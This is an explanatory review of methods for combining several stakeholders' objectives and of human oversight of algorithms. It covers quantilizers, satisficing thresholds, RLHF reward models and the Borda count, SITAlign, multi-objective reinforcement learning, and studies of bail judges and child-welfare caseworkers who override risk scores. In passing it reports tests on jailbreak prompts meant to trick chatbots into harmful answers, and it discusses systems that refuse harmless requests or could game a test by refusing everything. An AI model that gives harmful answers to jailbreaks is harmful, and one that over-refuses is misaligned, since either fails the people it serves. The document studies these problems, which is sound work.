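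Jessica Taylor proposed a system called a quantilizer to limit extreme choices directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth if q is 0.1.

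Suppose human planners are equally likely to produce any of 1,000 bus timetables. One has a hidden fault that would cost £1 million but makes the timetable look cheapest, so it ranks first.

| Method | Chance of choosing the faulty timetable | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the human planners | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |
| Pick at random from the top tenth | 1 in 100 | £10,000 |
| Pick at random from the top hundredth | 1 in 10 | £100,000 |
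| Pick the best | Certain | £1,000,000 |

The quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The same bound limits Armstrong's problem. If people would hand the decision to a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions will do so at most once in 100,000.

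The guarantee depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If human planners often make a harmful choice, a quantilizer may make it even more often. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if a harm occurs only after a particular sequence of ten choices, picking from the top tenth each time could make that sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

*When to use quantilization* explains that the method gives the best guarantee when unscored effects can be very harmful but not very beneficial. If the possible losses have a known limit, the system may do better by optimising. If unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the only way to get any guarantee is to copy the trusted distribution. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer in practice, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

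### Separate thresholds for several stakeholders

When several stakeholders have their own thresholds, one bad forecast can cause the council to break its promise to one of them. Suppose a plan has a forecast of 50 for each stakeholder, each threshold is 40, and the true scores are normally distributed around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 10. The plan has an 84 per cent chance of satisfying any one stakeholder. If the errors are independent, the chance of satisfying both of two stakeholders is 71 per cent, and the chance of satisfying all of ten is only 18 per cent. A plan can therefore look much safer than it is when every forecast is 10 points above its threshold.

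Robust satisficing can use the least secure stakeholder's margin. The council divides each neighbourhood's margin above its threshold by its error scale, then chooses the plan for which the lower result is highest. Take plan C, which gives each neighbourhood 50, and plan E, which gives North 60 and South 48. With thresholds of 40 and error scales of 10 for North and 5 for South, the results are:

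| | North's robustness | South's robustness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Plan E | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Plan E is more robust. Doubling the scale for South wouldn't change this, because South's margin and error would both double. The council can therefore rank the plans without deciding how many points for North are worth one point for South.

This convenience has a drawback, because the size of a forecast error does not measure how much harm a failure would cause. If a missed threshold closes a clinic in South but only delays a street festival in North, equal robustness gives South too little protection. The rule also gives extra protection to neighbourhoods with poor data, since a larger error scale requires a larger margin. That may be fair to a neighbourhood the council has neglected to survey, but it could reward one that withholds information.

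Long and colleagues give each objective its own target and minimise a weighted sum of the fragilities. The choice of weights therefore affects whose target is more exposed to errors. For example, one plan might have fragilities of 1 for North and 9 for South, and another might have 6 for both. Equal weights favour the first plan, because its fragilities add up to 10 rather than 12, although South bears almost all the risk. A council that wants to protect the more exposed neighbourhood should minimise the larger fragility instead, which favours the second plan.

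The council could also combine thresholds with Taylor's idea by taking a trusted set of plans, discarding any that fail a stakeholder's minimum, and picking at random from the rest. If half the plans pass, no plan becomes more than twice as likely to be picked as it was from the full set, so no stakeholder's expected harm can more than double. But each extra threshold can shrink the set. If ten stakeholders each independently accept half the plans, only about one plan in a thousand satisfies them all, and expected harm could be about a thousand times as high as with a random pick from the full set.

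## Comparisons of thresholds and single objectives in machine learning

Robust satisficing requires a forecast and a threshold for each stakeholder. The developers of a chatbot usually have neither. They show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and use the pooled answers to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, combines many people's opinions into one objective function, although nobody has chosen a rule for combining them.

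### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule this training applies. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring response X to response Y is

e^u(X) ÷ (e^u(X) + e^u(Y)),

where u is a response's score. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if X leads by one point, it is 73 per cent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

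The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people want different things, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of being preferred to another response. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can give each response any score.

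Suppose 60 per cent of users rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X.

| Response | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most users rank X first, but Y gets the highest score. The model gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce all three comparisons. The best fit matches each response's average instead, and therefore predicts that Y would beat X 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

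Y may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the Borda count's usual weaknesses apply. If the developers left out Z, X would win by 60 to 40, and X's supporters can make X win by falsely ranking Y last.

With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, which ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are students from well-off families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20 per cent. Average utility rises by 9.2 points, but the reward model learns to give a higher score to the response that omits the grant.

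More data would not help, because the poorer students would give the same answers if they gained only 1 point, even though mentioning the grant would then lower average utility by 0.6 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for this reason no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Pooled training recovers it if people's opinions vary independently and in the same way for every response, but opinions on the Pell Grant vary far more than opinions on most other content.

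A developer can't repair this by setting a minimum for low-income students, because the pooled data don't record who gave which answer.

### Scoring responses by their worst reviews

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. They tested it on comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. A model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion used for each choice.

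The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They also checked how often the models agreed with people about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Training data and score used | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
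|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1 per cent of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range of scores because the two halves of the data conflict on it, so scoring it by the bottom of the range penalises it heavily. This nearly halved the preference for harmful responses, but reduced agreement on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. The range did not help on its own, since using its average did worse than using an ordinary score. A second version of the model reduced the preference for harmful responses less, to 20.3 per cent.

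The researchers mention the more direct approach of training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining them explicitly. This requires developers to know which question each person was answering.

### A minimum for harmlessness

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) did keep the scores separate. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while holding another, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It works while a trained language model is generating text, so different users could have different thresholds without anyone retraining the model.

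A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign samples ten candidate tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be after each of them. It then makes a token more likely the higher its value of

helpfulness + λ × harmlessness.

The user sets the threshold, and SITAlign estimates its Lagrange multiplier, the weight λ, again for every token. The method therefore uses a weighted sum at each step.

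The threshold applies to the expected score, not to each response. Suppose the harmlessness threshold is −12, and one token would lead to a response that scores −20 and another to one that scores −5. Choosing the first token 46 per cent of the time and the second otherwise gives an average of −11.9, which meets the threshold even though nearly half the responses score well below it.

The researchers set the threshold for harmlessness at −12, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, classified over 90 per cent of responses that scored −12 or better as harmless. A developer might still find the failure rate too high.

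They tested SITAlign on three tasks with small language models:

- answering potentially dangerous requests, with a minimum for harmlessness
- ordinary conversation, with a minimum for humour
- summarising texts, with a minimum for faithfulness to the original

The main objective was helpfulness in the first two tasks and summary quality in the third. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with those of an unmodified model, and counted how often each method won or tied. They set the thresholds so that SITAlign would win or tie about half the time on the second criterion. They compared SITAlign mainly with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the criteria in a weighted sum.

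SITAlign did better than MOD on the main objective in all three tasks. Its rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher on the dangerous requests and about 10 per cent higher in conversation. MOD did better on harmlessness, humour and faithfulness. It might have matched SITAlign if the researchers had given more weight to helpfulness, but *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* doesn't state which weights MOD used. A fairer test would adjust the weights until both methods were equally harmless and then compare helpfulness.

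Raising the threshold made responses slightly more harmless at first, then had little further effect, while helpfulness fell. Chehade and colleagues take this as evidence that a threshold is sufficient. It could also mean that the small models, or the approximation used for λ, limited how harmless the responses could become.

### Compromise rules for loans

The criteria in these tests only loosely represent people. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) models the stakeholders directly. In its main experiment, which uses real records from the US lender Lending Club, a system decides whether to grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. The stakeholders are the bank, the applicant and a regulator who cares about both financial stability and access to credit.

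One model predicts whether the applicant will repay in full, in part or not at all. Others predict how much each stakeholder would value each combination of decision and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system combines these predictions to calculate each stakeholder's expected reward from each decision. If a bank values a full loan at 1 when the applicant repays it all and at 0 otherwise, and the chance of full repayment is 30 per cent, the bank's expected reward from a full loan is 0.3. The table gives invented expected rewards for one applicant.

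| Decision | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Smaller loan | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 0.162 |
| No loan | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The bank alone would refuse the loan. Maximising the sum of rewards selects the full loan, while maximising the lowest reward or the product selects the smaller one. Requiring a reward of at least 0.4 for everyone would also leave only the smaller loan, but Vineis and colleagues didn't test such a rule. All their compromise rules maximise a single number. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the closest to an aspiration level. It measures what fraction of the way each stakeholder gets from a fallback outcome to their ideal one, and maximises the smallest fraction.

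The researchers compared the compromise rules with decisions based only on predicted outcomes and with decisions that served a single stakeholder. The purely predictive decisions tended to be the most accurate but did worse on demographic parity, which measures how evenly a system treats different groups of applicants. Accuracy and fairness conflicted more when the researchers gave the bank and the applicant more selfish rewards. Better prediction models and more training data raised accuracy and profit, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared with one another.

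A second experiment used data from a trial of home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent as stakeholders. Maximising the children's predicted cognitive scores meant recommending visits for every family. The compromise rules also accounted for cost and equity, so they could show how different choices would distribute the benefits.

A system built only for accuracy unsurprisingly does poorly on fairness. A predictive system trained with an explicit penalty for unequal approvals would have been a stronger baseline, but Vineis and colleagues didn't compare their rules with methods that change the training. Their framework also needs a weighted sum at the end to pick the best compromise rule, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy, profit and fairness each count.

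### Compromises that training fails to find

A threshold helps only if the system learns a solution that meets it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests how many good compromises different reinforcement-learning methods find. In the first test, a simulated submarine looks for treasure, and more valuable treasure lies further away. The test has ten undominated solutions, each with a different balance between treasure and travel.

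Two of the methods reduce the objectives to one number. The first uses a weighted sum, which can't select a compromise where the Pareto front curves inward. The second, called Chebyshev scalarisation, measures how far each objective is from an ideal level, multiplies the distances by weights and tries to minimise the largest result. It resembles Wierzbicki's reference point method. The researchers trained both with 11 sets of weights. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of undominated results as it learns. The table gives averages over ten trials.

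| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found (out of 10) | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Hypervolume (highest possible 801.8) | 777.7 | 779.3 | 801.8 |

Of the ten solutions, the weighted sum found only the two extremes, a treasure worth 1 at a travel cost of 1 and a treasure worth 18.61 at a travel cost of 8.64. If someone wants a treasure worth at least 1.5 at a travel cost of no more than 5, two of the ten qualify, with treasures worth 1.62 and 1.96. A program trained on weighted sums would find neither.

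Hypervolume, a common measure of success, is the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions dominate. The weighted sum scored 97 per cent of the maximum even though it missed eight out of ten solutions. A researcher who looked only at this number would hardly notice that almost all the compromises were missing.

Chebyshev scalarisation can select solutions in dents, so the dents don't explain its poor result. Shah and Jeewa found that both it and the weighted sum discovered some solutions during training and later lost them. They suspect a bias towards certain kinds of solution. Chebyshev scalarisation probably also did poorly because its best next move depends on how much treasure the submarine has already collected and how far it has travelled, which the program doesn't track.

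In the second test, a program moved through four rooms and collected three kinds of object. Here the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. With 64 sets of weights, it found 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9, according to the paper's table (the text gives 14 and 11), and its hypervolume was 71.4 to Chebyshev's 49. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because it stores results for every combination of situation and action, and this test had too many combinations to store. Nobody knows how many solutions the test has, so even the weighted sum may have missed most of them.

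### Meeting aspirations without maximising

Another approach is to give the program the aspirations directly. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for an agent that makes a series of decisions with uncertain results. The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets its aspirations for several criteria on average. After each step, it recalculates what the agent still has to achieve and ensures that this remains possible.

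For example, suppose the council chooses one of its four plans in each of two years and wants each neighbourhood to have an expected total score of at least 100. By choosing at random between plans, it can achieve any pair of expected scores for a year within the triangle with corners at plans A, B and D. Plan C lies inside this triangle.

| First year | Still needed for North | Still needed for South | Possible? |
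|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 90 | Yes, with B |
| Plan B | 90 | 0 | Yes, with A |
| Plan C | 50 | 50 | Yes, with C |
| Plan D | 60 | 60 | No |

The agent can therefore start with A, B or C. Dima and colleagues' algorithm uses simplices, which are triangles when there are two criteria, to approximate what is achievable in longer, more complicated problems.

Like a quantilizer, the agent has some freedom left because it isn't maximising. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to apply safety criteria, such as avoiding actions with drastic side effects. The algorithm also requires every expected total to reach a minimum, which a single Markovian reward generally can't do. To do this, it keeps track of the past by passing the remaining aspirations on to the next step.

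The guarantee covers only averages. After choosing C in the first year, the council could therefore still toss a coin between A and B in the second, which would leave one neighbourhood with a total of 60.

### Whose scores and whose thresholds

The four experimental studies differ in how closely they resemble a decision about real stakeholders.

| Study | Source of the scores | Who set a threshold | Single-objective competitor |
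|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Comparisons by human raters | Nobody, though the researchers chose the bottom 1 per cent | Standard reward model trained on the same data |
| Chehade and colleagues | Reward models, with GPT-4 as the judge | The researchers | Weighted sum with unstated weights |
| Vineis and colleagues | The researchers' own formulas, plus random noise | Nobody | Prediction alone, or one stakeholder's interests |
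| Shah and Jeewa | The rules of simulated games | Nobody | Weighted sums with tuned training settings and many sets of weights |

These studies show that how scores are combined can change the outcome substantially, even when the predictions are the same. But only Chehade and colleagues tested a threshold, and none of the studies asked people affected by a decision what would be enough for them. The results therefore don't establish whether satisficing serves stakeholders better than a well-chosen objective.

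Satisficing did worse on harmlessness in the one direct test, which is expected because the method stops improving a criterion once it reaches its minimum. This matters only if the minimum was too low. The Chebyshev rule's poor result in the four-rooms test is harder to excuse, because it found fewer solutions and they covered a smaller region.

### Objectives that depend on the situation

All these experiments fix in advance which scores count. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that advanced AI systems often fail because they pursue the wrong objective for the situation. For example, summarising a document may be harmless if the user owns it, but may breach another person's privacy if it contains their data.

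Zhou and colleagues prove that fixed weights can't give the right answer in two cases that need different answers if the scores leave out the relevant difference between them. Suppose two documents need different responses, but for each one a summary scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for privacy, while asking the user for more information scores 2 and 10. Any set of weights then gives the same answer for both documents. Zhou and colleagues accept that a weighted sum can work once the scores reflect the difference. Thresholds have the same limitation, since a minimum privacy score of 5 would block both summaries and a minimum of 3 would allow both.

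Zhou and colleagues propose that a system should first work out which constraints apply to the situation, then discard every action that breaks one, and then choose the best of the rest. Asking a question, refusing and referring the matter to a person all count as actions. This is the usual combination of minimum requirements and optimisation, except that the requirements change from case to case.

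They consider a single objective sufficient if its score ranks actions much as the people responsible would, rarely leads the system to break a constraint, and stays reliable under unusual conditions. Writing computer code that must pass a set of tests often comes close to meeting these conditions.

Under the proposal, much of the difficulty shifts to recognising the situation. A system that mistakes a dangerous request for a routine one will apply too few constraints, and one that makes the opposite mistake will refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues report no experiments, but they describe a suitable test using pairs of similar requests that call for different treatment. The test would count unnecessary refusals as well as broken constraints, because otherwise a system that refused everything could get a perfect score.

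## What human reviewers add to automated decisions

Zhou and colleagues propose a system that can refer cases to a person. Referral helps only if the person is likely to decide those cases better than the system would. Researchers have studied whether people do so in hundreds of experiments and in a few courts and public agencies. Most of these studies judge decisions by the outcome the software tries to predict, which can be unfair to reviewers who also care about other things.

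### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

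On average, combinations of people and automated systems did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combinations did worse in tasks with a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether a review is fake. They did better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

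Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Combining them improved on both when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, an AI system was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

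Few of these experiments used generative AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
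| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same. The second comparison in the 2026 review uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, and the margins of error for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the table doesn't show that combinations have become worse. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some mistakes may remain.

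The newer studies found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. They also cover only peer-reviewed work, which usually appears well after the models it tests. If people still lower performance when the AI is better alone, giving them the final say will reduce accuracy in more decisions as models improve. But if a person must make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, it matters more whether AI improves on people working alone, and it usually does.

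### Judges who override a bail algorithm

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city where an algorithm recommends release or detention by awarding points for factors such as age and criminal record. Judges may override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

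A lenient judge may see more missed court dates and new arrests just because more defendants are free. To avoid mistaking leniency for poor judgement, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

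The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the differences between judges to estimate how misconduct would change as the release rate approached 100 per cent.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone.

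The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues but made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while those of the more accurate judges hardly changed.

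Other studies of bail are less favourable to algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a widely used risk score made more mistakes than judges did alone. It also describes a randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it.

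### Staff who noticed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault meant that some scores were calculated from wrong data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones. The table covers reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

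| Displayed score | Reports that staff investigated | Investigations that led the county to provide services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff couldn't see that the score was wrong, but they were about twice as likely to investigate when it was too low. The results of those investigations suggest they were right to.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The software flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. The fault may therefore have led to some unnecessary investigations.

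De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff noticed the software's mistakes partly because they heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions without a score. They couldn't test these explanations because they were studying past decisions. If experience without the software mattered, staff hired after its introduction may be worse at noticing its mistakes.

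The two field studies are compatible because they tested different things. The bail study tested whether judges could improve on an algorithm that was working normally, while the hotline study tested whether staff noticed when the software had the wrong data. The hotline study doesn't show that staff would have improved on a correct score. People may be useful for catching faults even if their other overrides make decisions less accurate. If so, an agency could tell reviewers to look for missing or incorrect facts and leave the weighing to the software.

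### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as when a child in danger has a risk score that is too low. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice, such as by investigating a family only because its score is mistakenly high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found people over-rely on machines more when tasks are complex or time is short. Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful system after seeing it make a mistake.

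London police officers who checked matches suggested by a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct at three times the true rate (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to check the system.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in one study the influence of the recommendations declined over time. But people can follow a recommendation for reasons other than trust. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing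 the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

### Oversight that protects the system

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

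Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may only support decisions judges would have made anyway. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, so its errors matter.

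Human oversight can also shift blame onto staff who don't control the decision. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story by the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. The gate staff had two seats left and gave them to the first two people on the list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. They faced the angry passengers but had no say in how many tickets the airline sold. A caseworker who signs hundreds of automated refusals a day may be in a similar position.

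Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, since the hotline staff caught some errors and a few bail judges beat the algorithm. But this variation strengthens the case for his remedy. An agency should test its reviewers because it can't know in advance whether they will resemble the best judges or the rest.

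Such a test has to cover more than whether a person was present. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on online content moderation, identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. It also finds that academic disciplines differ considerably in what they mean by a "human in the loop". Two platforms could therefore both claim to have one while giving moderators very different jobs.

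Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the link between one reviewer and one machine. Professionals learn from colleagues who disagree with them, but may stop asking for advice if software always offers a confident answer. They also need to work with the developers who can correct a recurring fault and with the people their decisions affect. Banks's account is theoretical and does not test how much these relationships improve decisions. It fits the difference between the hotline staff, who heard directly from callers, and the bail judges, who usually decided from a written report before the hearing began.

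### Omitted payoff bias

Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 20 per cent chance of committing another crime and the second a 25 per cent chance, but jailing the second would put two children into care. If the judge releases the second defendant for the children's sake, the expected crime rate rises. Anyone who grades the decision by crime alone will conclude that the judge is bad at predicting crime, even if the judge knew both risks exactly.

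An algorithm may beat people on the outcome it predicts while doing worse on other outcomes they care about. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this omitted payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on New York City defendants' records to predict who would fail to appear in court. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. They then looked for other aims that might explain the judges' choices.

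- **Other crimes:** the same release rule would also have reduced arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, so the judges were not accepting more missed court dates in return for less violence.
- **Racial equality:** the researchers required the algorithm to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. It still achieved almost all of the reduction.
- **Aims missing from the data:** in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. These judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

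The first two tests are convincing for the aims they cover. The third is weaker, since Albright's results suggest that judges may follow a recommendation because it makes a decision less risky for them, even when they have good reasons to decide otherwise.

Angelova and colleagues ran similar checks in the city they studied. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial equality doesn't explain the other judges' mistakes.

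According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan analysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. The results of using the algorithm for every decision depended on which policy preferences Rambachan assumed.

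Bail is an unusually easy case, because judges in both cities are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a defendant for the sake of the defendant's children would be breaking the rules, even if many people would sympathise. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims at once. It is hard to apply to most decisions that affect many stakeholders for the same reason.

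Reviewers can add bad aims to a decision as well as good ones. When judges in Virginia departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, their leniency tended to vary with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences. Some of these departures may reflect mercy and others prejudice, but both count as errors in a measure of accuracy. An agency could learn more by asking reviewers to record why they overrode the system, and whether they were correcting a fact or adding a consideration.

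Green doubts that reviewers can make up for missing considerations. In simulated cases, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. He concludes that an agency should either build the missing consideration into the algorithm or stop using the algorithm. This is good advice when the consideration is easy to measure, but it is harder to follow for something like a liver patient's quality of life, which an imperfect reviewer could at least consider.

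### Learning to defer

Software can also decide which cases need a person. In the method called learning to defer, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it, an algorithm either makes a prediction itself or passes the case to a person, taking both parties' accuracy into account. A simple version hands over a case when

person's expected loss + cost of review < machine's expected loss.

The expected loss is the chance of each kind of mistake multiplied by how bad that mistake would be. Suppose a benefits office counts every wrong decision as a loss of £100, and a caseworker's review costs £5. The error rates in the table are invented.

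| Type of claim | Software's error rate | Caseworker's error rate | Software's expected loss | Caseworker's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 2% | 4% | £2 | £9 | Software |
| A missing document | 10% | 7% | £10 | £12 | Software |
| Conflicting records | 20% | 8% | £20 | £13 | Caseworker |

When a document is missing, the caseworker is more accurate than the software, but not by enough to justify the cost of the review. The rule also shows why the software's uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to refer a case. If caseworkers made as many errors as the software on conflicting records, a review would cost £5 without improving accuracy.

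A rule for sending cases to people or software could avoid the performance losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, where people had to judge for themselves when to trust the machine. But the rule requires good estimates of how often people are wrong. In the bail study, even with nearly 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were better than the algorithm. An office that bases its rule on an average caseworker will send some cases to people who do worse than the software.

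### When people disagree about the loss

The £100 in the example is based on the assumption that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that the software and the caseworkers tend to make different mistakes on a group of difficult claims.

| Mistakes per 100 claims | Software | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing someone who is entitled | 10 | 3 |
| Paying someone who is not | 2 | 12 |

A charity for claimants counts a wrong refusal as a loss of £200, because the family may go hungry, and a wrong payment as £50. A taxpayers' group counts a wrong refusal as £50, because the claimant can appeal, and a wrong payment as £100. The table gives the total losses for 100 claims, including £500 for the caseworker's reviews.

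| Whose values | Software | Caseworker | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | £2,100 | £1,700 | Caseworker |
| Taxpayers' group | £700 | £1,850 | Software |

The charity and the taxpayers' group agree on every error rate but disagree about who should decide. More data would make the error rates more precise, but it can't establish how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong refusal. The deferral rule requires that ratio, just as a weighted sum requires its weights.

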